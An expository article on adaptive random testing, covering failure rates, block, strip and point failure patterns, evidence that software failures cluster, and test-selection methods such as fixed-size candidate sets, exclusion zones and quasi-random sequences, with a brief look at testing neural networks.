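# Adaptive Random Testing and Failure Regions, in Conventional Software and in Neural Networks

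## Random testing, failure rates and failure regions

Adaptive random testing (ART) is a family of methods for choosing the inputs on which to test software. ART draws inputs at random but keeps each new one well away from those already tried. It is based on the observation that the inputs that make an ordinary program fail tend to lie next to one another. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, trace the method to a 2001 journal paper and count 140 papers on it up to the end of 2017.

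If failures cluster, passes cluster too, so the close neighbours of a passed test will probably pass as well. This is a reason to spread tests apart until one fails, after which the tester can look for more failures nearby.

It is harder to say whether the advice still holds for a neural network, whose input may be a photograph or a page of text. Some researchers have started to act as if it does. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, apply ART to the prompts of language models. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also spread their tests out, as ART does, for agents that learn tasks such as balancing a pole by trial and error. When they mapped the failures of such agents, some formed compact blocks and others formed scattered points. Where failures are scattered, a passing test gives the tester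 no reason to avoid nearby inputs.

### Inputs, faults and failures

A small hypothetical program from *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) helps explain the terms used here. The program takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10. It should check whether x + y is greater than 4, but the programmer has typed 3 instead of 4. For most inputs the mistake makes no difference. If x is 6 and y is 5, the sum exceeds both 3 and 4, and if x and y are both 1, it exceeds neither, so the program takes the correct path in both cases. It takes the wrong path only when the sum is above 3 and no higher than 4, and it then returns a wrong output if the two paths give different results.

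The *input domain* is the set of all inputs the program can receive, here a square of side 10. A *failure-causing input* is one for which the output is wrong. A *failure region* is a connected set of such inputs. This program has only one, the diagonal band between the lines x + y = 3 and x + y = 4, which cuts across a corner of the square.

Software engineers call a wrong output a failure and the defect in the code that causes it a fault. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) points out that one fault can cause many failures. Here one mistyped digit causes every failure in the band. The tester wants to find the fault but can only observe failures.

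To observe a failure, a tester needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called a *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a predicate that accepts or rejects an observed behaviour of the system. Researchers often have an oracle readily available. For their experiments, Chen, Leung and Mak planted errors in 12 published numerical programs and used the unmodified originals to get the right answers. According to Barr and colleagues, most working testers have neither a formal specification nor an automated oracle, so somebody has to check each output by hand. Saving tests matters in large part because this checking may take a person's time even when running the program takes almost none.

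### How long random testing takes

*Random testing* (RT) means drawing inputs independently of one another, usually with every input equally likely. Its effectiveness depends on the *failure rate*, written θ (theta), which is the share of the input domain that causes failures. If the domain has d inputs and m of them cause failures, θ = m/d. For a continuous domain, areas replace counts. In the example, the triangle under the line x + y = 4 has area 8 and the triangle under x + y = 3 has area 4.5, so the band between them has area 3.5. The whole square has area 100, so θ is 3.5%.

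Each random test therefore has a 3.5% chance of exposing the fault, whatever happened on the tests before it. The probability that the first failure occurs on the nth test is (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹θ, since the n − 1 tests before it must all pass. *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* (Chen, Kuo and Merkel, 2004) shows that this geometric distribution holds for random testing with replacement, where the same input may be chosen more than once.

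The average follows from a short argument. Call it F. The tester always runs at least one test. With probability 1 − θ that test passes, and the tester is back at the start with F tests still to go on average. So F = 1 + (1 − θ)F, which gives

F = 1/θ.

For the mistyped program, the average is 1/0.035, or about 29 tests. Half of all attempts succeed within 20 tests, but about one in twenty needs more than 84.

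The derivation does not depend on the shape of the failure region. If the band were reshaped into a ring or split into a thousand specks with the same total area, random testing would still need 29 tests on average. ART is an attempt to use the region's shape to find a failure in fewer tests.

The formula assumes that tests are chosen with replacement, so the same input can be tested more than once. Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000), in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, observe that testers would rather not repeat tests, and that theorists allow repeats mainly because the mathematics is simpler. This hardly matters for large domains. If x and y could take only values in steps of 0.1, the domain would hold 10,201 inputs, 365 of which cause failures. Ruling out repeats would then cut the average from 27.95 tests to 27.87.

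The sampling method matters much more. Studies of random testing for finding faults normally assume uniform sampling, but a tester estimating a program's reliability in service may instead sample inputs as users would supply them, following an operational profile. If users of the example program entered only numbers between 0 and 2, the part of the band they could reach would fill an eighth of their smaller square. The failure rate would then be 12.5%, and finding the first failure would take eight tests on average. The code is the same in both cases, so a failure rate means little without its sampling method.

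### Three ways of scoring a test method

The *F-measure* is the average number of tests up to and including the first failure. Two older scores use a number of tests, n, fixed in advance. The *P-measure* is the probability that the n tests find at least one failure, which for random testing with replacement is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. The *E-measure* is the expected number of failures in the n tests, nθ.

The E-measure and P-measure can give quite different impressions of the same campaign. With 29 tests of the example program, the P-measure is only 64%, although the E-measure of just over 1 might suggest that the tester can count on a failure. In more than a third of such campaigns the tester finds nothing, and the average is still above one because other campaigns hit the band two or three times.

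Chen, Leung and Mak object to the E-measure, arguing that more failures need not mean more faults, or even more distinct failures. They object to the P-measure because it does not distinguish a test set that exposes one failure from one that exposes ten. They prefer the F-measure because it matches what they take to be normal practice, in which the team stops testing when a test fails and resumes only after repairing the fault. If teams work this way, a testing method is better when it needs fewer tests to find the first failure.

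This seems right for a program with a fault that someone can fix. But the F-measure has gaps too. It leaves out everything after the first failure, and it counts only the number of tests, not the time spent choosing them. That time is zero or nearly zero for random testing, but not for ART.

### What a second test adds

Suppose the first test of the example program is the point (2.2, 2.2). Its sum is 4.4, which is above both 3 and 4, so the test passes. The next random draw happens to be (2.1, 2.1), with a sum of 4.2, and it also passes. Chen, Leung and Mak call this second choice too "humble".

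Suppose the tester knows, as real testers would not, that a failure band with this slope and width runs from x + y = c to x + y = c + 1, but doesn't know c. The pass at 4.4 rules out every c between 3.4 and 4.4. A test at 4.2 can only detect bands with c between 3.2 and 4.2, so the only new positions it checks are those from 3.2 to 3.4, a length of 0.2. A test with a sum of 8, for example, would have checked a length of 1.0 in new positions, five times as much.

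Chen, Leung and Mak suggest keeping neighbouring tests at least 1 apart. That spacing is slightly wide, since the band measures 1 along either axis but only about 0.71 straight across. Distance can also be a poor proxy for new information when the failure region is long and thin. The points (4.4, 0) and (0, 4.4) are more than 6 units apart, but their coordinates have the same sum, so a tester who knows the slope of the band learns nothing from the second after trying the first.

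Spreading tests out helps when failure regions are large relative to the gaps between tests. If the band were only 0.01 wide, a test at (2.1, 2.1) would check as many new positions as a test anywhere else, because a distance of 0.1 along each axis would be large compared with the band's width.

### Block, strip and point

A program's *failure pattern* is the shape and location of its failure regions. In 1996, F. T. Chan and colleagues sorted failure patterns into three types, which the ART literature has used ever since. In a *block* pattern, the failures fill one or a few compact regions. In a *strip* pattern, they form a narrow, elongated region like the band above. In a *point* pattern, they are isolated inputs, or very small regions, scattered over the whole domain.

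All three can have the same failure rate. Take a program whose inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 possible inputs, and consider three different faults:

| Pattern | The program fails when | Failure-causing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Block | both numbers are between 40 and 59 | 400 |
| Strip | the first number is between 40 and 43 | 400 |
| Point | both numbers are multiples of 5 | 400 |

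In each case θ is 4% and random testing needs 25 tests on average. But the cases are very different for a tester who tries to learn from passes. Suppose the tester knows that a 20 by 20 block of failing inputs lies somewhere in the domain. One passed test, away from the edges, rules out 400 possible placements of the block. A second pass one step to the right rules out only 20 more, while a distant one rules out another 400. With the multiples of 5, the input (41, 41) passes even though (40, 40), diagonally next to it, fails, so a pass gives the tester no reason to choose a distant input next.

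Real failure regions need not be rectangles. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) counts a roughly circular region as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip, and cites earlier studies that found blocks and strips more often than points. The boundaries between the types are loose, and whether a pattern counts as "point" depends partly on how many tests can be run. With only fifty tests, for example, a thousand tiny blocks are effectively isolated points.

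### A neural network as the thing under test

To a tester, a trained neural network is a function from a long list of numbers to a label or a text. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network computes its output using weights, which are numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted to fit a large set of examples. Nobody has specified which pixel values make a cat, so the oracle is typically a label that a person gave the picture. There is also no mistaken line of code to find when the output is wrong. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) question whether it makes sense to say that a misbehaving network contains a fault, since people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's errors emerge from training and some are expected.

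The literature has not settled that question. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a wrong classification does not necessarily imply a bug, since no network can guarantee complete accuracy. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) hold that a misprediction (a wrong output on an input that has a right answer) does imply a fault, but they grant that it cannot be traced to a faulty statement and that the remedy is retraining. Failure regions can be defined under either view, because the definition requires an oracle but not a fault.

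The F-measure is less useful for neural networks. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested image classifiers with accuracies between about 83% and 88%, so θ was between 12% and 17%, and random testing would take six to eight tests on average to find a first misprediction. Those were small networks of an old design, and better ones fail less often. Still, a developer who expects hundreds of mispredictions, and who will retrain the network instead of correcting a line of code, has little reason to stop at the first.

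Language models complicate the oracle too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the same query can produce different and equally acceptable answers on different runs. Yoon and colleagues run each input several times and count it as a pass if at least half of the outputs match the expected answer. The boundary of a failure region then depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

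Uniform sampling, which was harmless for x and y, doesn't work for pictures. A list of 3,072 numbers drawn uniformly at random will almost certainly look like static, which has no correct label to check the network's answer against. Testers of image classifiers therefore draw from a collection of real pictures, and any failure rate they report is a rate for that collection.

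## Why the failures of conventional programs cluster

A conventional program handles most inputs the same way it handles their neighbours. It compares the input with a few fixed values, takes a branch based on the result, and applies the same formula to every input on that branch. The conditions in the code therefore divide the input domain into pieces, and all the inputs in a piece follow the same *path*, or sequence of statements. A mistake on one path can only affect inputs that follow that path.

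### Three small faults

Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, give a short faulty program for each of the three failure patterns. The fragments below follow theirs. Suppose that x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 possible inputs. The first fragment has a wrong formula on one path:

```
if 0 < x < 10 and 0 < y < 10:
    z = x            # should be z = 2*x
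else:
    z = 2*y
```

The condition is true when both numbers are between 1 and 9, and the formula is wrong for every such input, so the failures fill a block of 81 inputs.

In the second fragment both formulas are right and the condition is wrong:

```
if y <= 0:           # should be y <= 1
    z = x - 2*y
else:
    z = x + 2*y
```

Only inputs with y = 1 now take the wrong branch. These failures form a strip along the border between the two paths. The strip runs the whole length of the domain because the condition doesn't depend on x, and its width equals the error in the bound. If the correct bound had been 5, the strip would be five units wide.

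The third fragment uses %, which gives the remainder after a division:

```
if x % 4 == 0 and y % 4 == 0:
    z = x - y        # should be z = x + y
else:
    z = x * y
```

The mistake is a wrong formula on one path, as it was for the block. But this condition selects inputs by their remainders, so the failures lie four units apart over the whole square. Of the 625 inputs that reach the faulty line, 600 fail. The other 25 pass because y = 0 makes x − y equal to x + y.

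Exact comparisons and hash functions also scatter failures. A condition such as x == 37 and y == 52 isolates a single input. A hash function turns an input into a number, which a program can use to choose where to store the input. Programmers design these functions to send similar inputs to unrelated numbers. If a program has 100 storage slots and mishandles one of them, about one input in a hundred fails, and the neighbours of a failing input are no more likely to fail than any other input.

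### Reaching the fault is not enough

If the inputs on each path either all failed or all passed, one test per path would find every fault. Testers who divide the input domain into pieces hope for similar uniformity within each piece. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) cites Weyuker and Jeng's observation that it is extremely unusual for every piece to be uniform.

*Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991) explains the clustering with three conditions for a failure. The input has to reach the faulty code, the code has to produce a wrong internal value, and that value has to propagate to the output. The failure region is the set of inputs that meet all three conditions.

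Their worked example is a Pascal function that takes the position, width and length of a rectangle and decides whether it spans at most 90 degrees of the view from the origin. On one line the programmer used the wrong corner. Take a rectangle 4 units tall, centred at the viewer's height, with its nearest side 1 unit to the left. It spans about 127 degrees. If it is 2 units wide, the faulty line computes about 97 degrees, which is still more than 90, so the function returns the right answer. If it is 4 units wide, the faulty line computes about 85 degrees and the function returns the wrong answer. Every wider rectangle in the same position fails too. The failure region is therefore a solid part of the set of inputs that reach the faulty line, and the 90-degree threshold later in the code sets one of its edges.

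### Bishop's argument for "blob" defects

Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, argued that failure regions of this kind, which he called "blob" defects, are likely in any program. He treated a program as a chain of functions, one of them faulty, and assumed that this function fails over a continuous range of values, as one would expect from a misplaced boundary, a wrong table entry or too little precision for small numbers. The shape of the failure region depends on the code before and after the fault.

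Suppose the earlier code adds x and y, and the faulty function mishandles sums between 3 and 4. The failing inputs are then all the pairs with a sum in that range, and they form the same diagonal band as the mistyped program in the previous section. A more complicated formula would bend the band, but as long as the formula is smooth and doesn't double back on itself, the band stays in one piece.

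If the formula gives the same values for separate ranges of inputs, one fault can have several failure regions. For example, if the earlier code squares x and the fault affects squares between 1 and 4, the program fails for x between 1 and 2 and between −2 and −1. Remainders are an extreme case. A program that mishandles one of the remainders after division by 4 fails on a quarter of all whole numbers, no two of them adjacent.

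Later code can hide errors. If the program outputs the larger of two values, an error in the smaller one doesn't affect the output as long as that value stays smaller. Bishop calls this error masking. Masking removes parts of the failure region and leaves sharp corners.

Bishop concluded that the shape of a failure region depends more on where the fault is in the program than on what the fault is. So a tester who knew the calculation leading up to a fault could predict roughly which direction its failure region runs in, but not how thick it is. The argument is convincing for programs that mostly do arithmetic on measurements. By the same reasoning, failures should be scattered in a program that mostly hashes, looks things up and tests for equality.

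### What researchers saw when they looked

The earliest work that the ART literature cites for clustering is White and Cohen's *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (1980). It concerns *domain errors*, faults in a branch condition that send some inputs down the wrong path. *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008) describes the strategy as dividing the input domain by execution path and picking tests on or near the borders, which is the right place to look for a strip like the one in the second fragment.

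In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) plotted the failure regions of real programs to learn whether a program that had just failed could recover by retrying with a slightly altered input. That depends on how far away the nearest passing input is. The programs came from an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile launch decision program from one specification. Each version ran on a million random inputs.

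*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) contains an earlier text of the paper that describes the scans. Ammann and Knight started from a failure, varied two inputs over a regular grid while holding the others fixed, and marked each grid point where the output was wrong. They show two cross sections and call them typical. One comes from a 30-dimensional domain, with grid points 0.2 apart, and the other from an 18-dimensional domain, with grid points 0.000001 apart. At these resolutions, both regions were "solid rather than diffuse", with no passing points inside.

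The size of a failure region matters as much as its solidity. The inputs were coordinates of radar points between −40 and 40, which the original experiment had rounded to the nearest 0.1. A region visible only at a grid spacing of a millionth is almost certainly smaller than that rounding step. A tester choosing among the rounded inputs would therefore see it as an isolated point, even though it is a solid block at the finer spacing.

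The recovery experiment better indicates how common such tiny regions were. Ammann and Knight took failing inputs for seven faults and moved every radar point a small distance in a random direction. For four of the faults, a move of 0.001, on axes 80 units long, made the failure disappear almost every time. Another fault still caused a failure 87% of the time after a move of 0.1. So only three of the seven regions were large enough for a failing input to be a useful guide to inputs even 0.001 away.

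NASA ran its own series of studies, which Dunham and Finelli (1990) summarize in *Real-time software failure characterization*. Shimeall and colleagues report that Dunham and Finelli scanned other software in the same way as Ammann and Knight and called the regions "error crystals". According to Chen and colleagues' 2019 review, Finelli's 1991 paper on the NASA experiments also concluded that the programs produced errors whenever the inputs came from certain contiguous regions.

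Bishop came to the question after a puzzling result in reliability tests. He ran two Fortran programs, both with known faults, that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When he drew each input independently, the chance of failure stayed constant over time. When he moved the inputs by small random steps, as real sensor readings would move, the chance of failure fell the longer a program had gone without one. Clustering would explain this, because the inputs are still next to a failure region just after a failure and are likely to be further away with each step.

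To check, for each fault he plotted 15 two-dimensional slices around a known failure. All 30 faults had contiguous failure regions, though many were so angular and elongated that he thought "blob" was a poor name for them. The random-step result is useful support because those steps change all the inputs at once, whereas a slice varies only two.

A slice can also make a failure region look larger than it is. One of the faults Bishop studied caused a failure on only one input in 10,000, yet it filled some slices completely. The failure depended on just one or two variables, so any slice that held those variables at their failing values and varied two others contained only failures.

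Later work broadened the evidence somewhat. Chan and colleagues (1996) held that block and strip patterns are more common than point patterns. Van der Meulen and colleagues collected a large number of programs by different authors in several languages and found that failures often clustered. Schneckenburger and Mayer addressed the question directly in *Towards the Determination of Typical Failure Patterns* (2007). *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists their paper among the independent observations of contiguous regions.

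### How much this evidence can support

These observations are less independent than one might assume from the number of papers. *An Experiment in Software Reliability* (Dunham and Lauterbach, 1988) studied three versions of a radar-tracking program for NASA and mentions that Knight's group used a paraphrase of the same specification. Much of the early evidence therefore comes from two problems, launching a missile and shutting down a reactor, and both consist largely of comparing calculated quantities with thresholds. Programs of this kind should have solid failure regions, according to Bishop's argument.

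The samples also over-represent large regions, because a fault has to cause a failure before anyone can scan around it, and random tests hit large regions more often than small ones. Bishop acknowledged that his application was fairly simple and that many of his faults were large ones found during development, unlike those that remain in software already in use. Dunham and Lauterbach's list of real faults includes a condition written with "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". If the inputs are real numbers, this condition fails only when a value exactly equals the bound. The failure region therefore has no width, so neither random nor evenly spread tests are likely to hit it.

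I think the scans are good evidence that numerical programs tend to fail in connected regions, but much weaker evidence that those regions are usually big enough for a tester to exploit.

They provide very little evidence about programs that take strings, objects or configurations, where it isn't obvious which inputs are neighbours. For example, a program might mishandle any name containing an apostrophe. If two names are neighbours when they differ by one character, the failures do cluster, since most ways of altering one character of "O'Brien" leave the apostrophe in place. But every name that passes also has a neighbour that fails, made by inserting an apostrophe, so a pass gives the tester no reason to try a very different name next.

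Configurations can behave similarly. If a program has 20 on-off settings and crashes when two particular ones are both on, a quarter of all configurations crash. Changing any one of the other 18 settings in a crashing configuration leaves it crashing, but every configuration is at most two changes away from a crash. In both examples the failing inputs are connected, yet there is little reason to spread tests out, because no part of the domain is far from a failure.

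### Mapping a region from a single failure

After a test fails, a tester may want to know how far the failure region extends. Shimeall and colleagues determine this from the code by working out their three conditions along every path through the fault. This describes the region exactly, but someone has to find the fault first. They considered the manual method too slow and taxing for large programs, so they built five partly automated tools.

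Other methods need only the failing input. Ahmad and Oriol's tool, ADFD, runs every input within a set distance of the failure, which is possible for whole numbers but not for real numbers. A method by Huang, Sun and colleagues searches for the boundary instead. It steps from the failing input in some direction and keeps going while the tests fail. When a test passes, it turns back and halves the step.

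In the mistyped program from the previous section, for example, the input (1.7, 1.7) fails because its sum lies between 3 and 4. Suppose the search starts by increasing x by 1. The test at x = 2.7 passes, the half-step back to 2.2 fails, and the quarter-step forward to 2.45 passes. After these three tests, the tester knows the edge lies between 2.2 and 2.45 (it is at 2.3). Repeating this in many directions gives a set of failing points close to the boundary. The method estimates the region as the smallest convex shape that contains these points.

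Huang and colleagues tried this on six numerical programs in which they had planted faults:

| Program | Number of inputs | Shape of the failure region |
|---|---|---|
| airy | 1 | line segment |
| gammq | 2 | strip at 45 degrees to the axes |
| bessj | 2 | right-angled triangle |
| expint | 2 | irregular |
| triangle | 3 | irregular |
| cel | 4 | strip parallel to the axes |

The choice of directions matters most for thin regions. In simulations with regions 100 times as long as they were wide, searching in fixed directions recovered anything from the whole region to less than a tenth of it, depending on the region's tilt. Varying the directions gave much steadier results. All the versions did worse as the number of dimensions rose, even within the simulations' maximum of four.

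The method assumes a single convex region. If the real region has a dent in it, the estimate will include some inputs that pass. The method also uses many tests. These experiments used up to 5,000 boundary points per program, and each point took several runs to find. The method is therefore practical only with an automated oracle.

Because Huang and colleagues planted the faults to produce a failure region, their table can't show how often real faults produce one. It does show that a region can be far from a compact block. In cel, the failure depends only on the second of the four inputs, so the region spans the full range of the other three. Two inputs in the same region can therefore lie at opposite ends of the domain in three of its four dimensions.

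## How adaptive random testing picks the next input

Fixed-size-candidate-set ART (FSCS) was the first version of the method and is the most studied. Many papers use "ART" to mean FSCS. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists this as a misconception, because ART also includes methods that spread tests in quite different ways.

### Choosing by distance

An FSCS run starts with one random test. If it passes, the tester draws k new random inputs, the *candidates*, and measures how far each one is from the nearest test that has already passed. The tester runs the candidate with the largest distance and discards the others. This repeats with new candidates until a test fails.

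```
passed = []
t = random_input()
while output_is_right(t):
    passed.append(t)
    best = -1
    repeat k times:
        c = random_input()
        d = min(dist(c, p) for p in passed)
        if d > best:
            best = d
            t = c
report t             # the first failure
```

If E is the set of passed tests and C the set of candidates, the next test is the c in C with the largest value of

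min { dist(c, e) : e in E }.

This is the *max-min* criterion. For numerical inputs, dist is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …).

Take inputs that are pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, and suppose that (2, 3), (8, 7) and (5, 9) have passed. With k = 3, the tester might draw these candidates:

| Candidate | Distance to (2, 3) | Distance to (8, 7) | Distance to (5, 9) | Nearest |
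|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2) | 1.12 | 7.43 | 7.43 | 1.12 |
| (9, 1) | 7.28 | 6.08 | 8.94 | 6.08 |
| (6, 6) | 5.00 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.24 |

The largest number in the last column is 6.08, so the tester runs (9, 1).

If the rule used the average distance to all tests instead of the distance to the nearest one, it could select a candidate that nearly repeats an earlier test. The candidate (2.5, 2) is close to the test (2, 3), but it is so far from the other two tests that its average distance is 5.33, compared with 3.47 for (6, 6). Without (9, 1) among the candidates, a rule based on averages would have selected (2.5, 2).

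With k = 1, FSCS is plain random testing. With a very large k, the next test would almost always land near the point farthest from all earlier tests, which here is the corner (10, 0). When Chen and colleagues introduced FSCS in 2004, they tried values of k from 2 to 100 on their 12 numerical programs. More candidates generally meant fewer tests before the first failure, but raising k above 10 made little difference, so they chose 10. Chen, Kuo and Liu (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing Based on Distribution Metrics*, call this setting close to optimal, and most other studies have used it.

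The benefit levels off, perhaps because each extra candidate improves the choice by less than the one before. When all inputs are ranked by their distance from the nearest passed test, the farthest of k random candidates ranks, on average, above a share k/(k + 1) of all inputs, which is 50% for one candidate, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The first nine extra candidates therefore add 41 percentage points and the next 90 add only 8, although every candidate requires the same number of distance calculations. The choice of 10 is based on programs with 30 to 200 statements and at most four inputs, so it may not be best for programs with hundreds of inputs.

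### Exclusion zones

In *Restricted random testing*, Chan, Chen and Towey put a zone around every passed test. Instead of comparing candidates, the tester draws random inputs until one falls outside all the zones, then uses that input as the next test.

The zones are circles of equal size, and their total area is a fixed percentage R of the input domain's area. With n passed tests in a domain of area A, each circle has a radius of √(RA/(πn)). If R is 150%, the three passed tests in the example each get a circle of area 50 and radius 3.99. The circles rule out (2.5, 2) and (6, 6) but allow (9, 1). After 100 passed tests, the radius shrinks to 0.69.

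R can exceed 100% because the circles overlap and extend past the edge of the domain. In *Controlling Restricted Random Testing*, Chan, Chen and Towey ran simulations on a square and found that a target of 100% actually excluded about 70% of the square after 10 tests and about 80% after 10,000.

Unlike FSCS, this method guarantees that each new test is at least one radius away from every earlier one. In FSCS, all ten candidates may fall close to earlier tests, and the tester still has to run one of them. The drawback of this method is the number of draws it rejects. It finds failures fastest when the zones cover nearly the whole domain, but if they cover 99% of it, the tester needs 100 draws on average to find one permitted input. If R is too high, there may be no permitted input at all.

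The zones can have shapes other than circles. *Which Type of Exclusion Region is Better for Restricted Random Testing?* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to compare circles, squares, and rectangles 2 or 80 times as long as wide. Circles did best when the failures filled a single square. When the failures filled a strip more than about 20 times as long as wide, the longest rectangles did best, and their lead grew as the strip got thinner.

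Their explanation is that when the failure region is a narrow strip, some inputs hardly affect whether the program fails, so it helps if tests differ on each input separately and not just in overall distance. A long thin zone stops later tests from nearly repeating an earlier value of one input. But testers rarely know the shape of the failure region beforehand, and the longest rectangles did clearly worse than circles on compact regions.

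### Dividing the domain

Partitioning methods avoid most distance calculations by cutting the input domain into parts and drawing the next test at random from a part that contains few tests or none. In *random partitioning*, the tests determine the cuts. A first test at (2, 3) divides a 10-by-10 square into four rectangles with areas of 6, 14, 24 and 56, and the next test comes from the largest. *Bisection* cuts the domain into equal halves, then halves those parts again as the tests fill them.

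This takes little computation because the tester only has to know which part each test fell in. But two tests in different parts can still be close together. If bisection has cut the square at x = 5 and y = 5, the points (4.9, 4.9) and (5.1, 5.1) lie in opposite quarters but are only 0.28 apart. *Towards an Improvement of Bisection-Based Adaptive Random Testing* (2017) describes bisection as lightweight but its failure detection as "not so ideal". One remedy the paper proposes is to place each cut according to where the test lies within its part.

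Chen, Huang and Zhou (2011), in *On adaptive random testing through iterative partitioning*, divide the input space into a grid of equal cells. The tester picks the next test from a cell that neither contains a passed test nor borders one that does, so each new test is at least one cell's width from every earlier one. When no such cell is left, the tester replaces the grid with a finer one.

Partitioning can also be combined with FSCS. In *The ART of Divide and Conquer*, Chow, Chen and Tse (2013) run FSCS on the whole square until it holds 16 tests, then cut the square into quarters. In their illustration, the quarters hold 4, 3, 4 and 5 tests. The next test goes into the quarter with 3, and FSCS saves time by comparing its candidates with only those 3 tests. Once every quarter holds 16 tests, the tester cuts each one into four.

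The number 16 comes from a calculation for purely random tests. Sixteen random tests have a 96% chance of putting at least one test in every quarter, whereas four have only a 9% chance. This matters because in an empty quarter FSCS has no earlier tests to measure distances from, so the next test there is purely random. Like bisection, the method is also weak at the borders, because it ignores earlier tests that lie just across them.

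### Changing the odds

Another family of methods draws inputs at random from a *test profile*, which sets how likely each input is to be chosen. After each pass, the tester sets the probability of that input to zero and makes other inputs more likely the farther they are from passed tests. If a program takes one number between 0 and 10 and has passed at 2 and 6, a triangular profile could rise from zero at 2 to a peak at 4 and fall back to zero at 6. Other profiles use a cosine, a semicircle or a power law.

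Exclusion zones are an extreme case of a test profile, with zero probability inside the zones and equal probabilities outside. A smooth profile has no sharp boundary and produces no rejected candidates if the tester can sample from it directly. However, it doesn't guarantee a minimum gap between tests, because an input close to a passed test still has a small chance of being picked. The tester also has to choose the profile's curve, and knowing that failures cluster isn't enough to determine which curve is right.

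A method by Zhou and colleagues, described in a survey by Huang and colleagues, assumes that failures cluster. If an input c causes a failure, the method assumes that another input at distance d also does so with probability exp(−d/β), where the constant β sets how far failures extend. The probability that all the passed tests would pass even though c fails is then the product of 1 − exp(−d/β) over those tests. A high value means that the passes so far are little evidence that c would pass.

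With β = 2, this product is 0.41 for (2.5, 2), 0.49 for (6, 6) and 0.92 for (9, 1), which ranks the candidates in the same order as FSCS. Zhou and colleagues use the ratio of two such products as the probability of moving from one candidate to another. Their method makes β an explicit guess about the size of the failure regions. If β is much larger than the real regions, the method steers tests away from places where a failure is still quite likely.

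### Sequences that fill the gaps

A *quasi-random sequence* is a list of points that a fixed formula spreads evenly. The simplest is the van der Corput sequence. Each of its points comes from writing a whole number (1, 2, 3 and so on) in binary and placing the digits in reverse order after the binary point. The number 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 0.5 in decimal. The number 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, or 0.25, and 3 is 11 and becomes 0.11, or 0.75. The next two points are 0.125 and 0.625. For programs with several inputs, the Halton sequence uses the same method with a different number base for each input, such as 2 for the first and 3 for the second.

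With a quasi-random sequence, the tester doesn't have to measure distances, so choosing a test takes about as much computation as choosing one at random. But these sequences lack randomness. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Randomized Quasi-Random Testing*, point out that only a limited number of distinct sequences exist and that the algorithms that generate them are mostly deterministic. If a sequence misses a small failure region, running it again will miss the region too.

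Several methods restore randomness, but each has a drawback. *Cranley-Patterson rotation* shifts every point by the same random amount and wraps around at the edge, so a shift of 0.3 turns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 into 0.8, 0.55 and 0.05. Its drawback is that the points mostly keep their positions relative to one another. *Owen's scrambling* rearranges the points more thoroughly, but the tester must set the number of tests in advance.

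Liu and Chen move each point by its own random amount before the common shift, and make these moves smaller as the sequence grows. With their parameter α set to 1, the first point can move by up to 0.25 and the next two by up to 0.125. A larger α makes the points more random and less evenly spread.

Two scores measure how evenly tests are spread. *Discrepancy* is the largest difference, over all parts of the domain, between a part's share of the tests and its share of the area. *Dispersion*, as Chen and colleagues computed it in 2009, is the largest distance from any test to its nearest neighbour. They replaced the distance rule in FSCS with each score in turn, choosing the candidate with the lowest score. Used alone, each score led to unevenly spread tests and poor failure detection in some situations.

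The worked example shows how this can happen with dispersion. The three passed tests have a dispersion of 6.71, because (2, 3) is that far from its nearest neighbour. Adding (9, 1) leaves the score unchanged, and adding (6, 6) lowers it to 5. Adding (2.5, 2) lowers it to 3.61, because (2, 3) now has a close neighbour. The rule therefore selects (2.5, 2), which nearly repeats (2, 3). Chen and colleagues got better results when they added the two scores to the distance rule instead of replacing it.

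### Rearranging a whole test set

The methods so far choose one test at a time. *Search-based* methods fix the number of tests at the start, place them at random, and then move them to spread them out better. Hill climbing, for example, makes small changes and keeps those that widen the smallest gap between any two tests. Simulated repulsion treats the tests as electric charges that push one another apart.

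One method of this kind uses *Voronoi cells*. Each test's cell contains the inputs that are closer to that test than to any other. In *Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*, Du, Faber and Gunzburger (1999) define a centroidal Voronoi tessellation as one in which every generating point is the centre of mass of its cell. Shahbazi, Tappenden and Miller (2013) proposed using these tessellations for software testing, in a paper also called *Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*.

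The tester gets close to such an arrangement by moving each test to the centre of its cell, redrawing the cells and repeating. For example, three tests at 1, 2 and 6 on a line from 0 to 10 have cells from 0 to 1.5, from 1.5 to 4 and from 4 to 10, so the tests move to 0.75, 2.75 and 7. With more rounds, they approach 1.67, 5 and 8.33, the centres of three equal cells.

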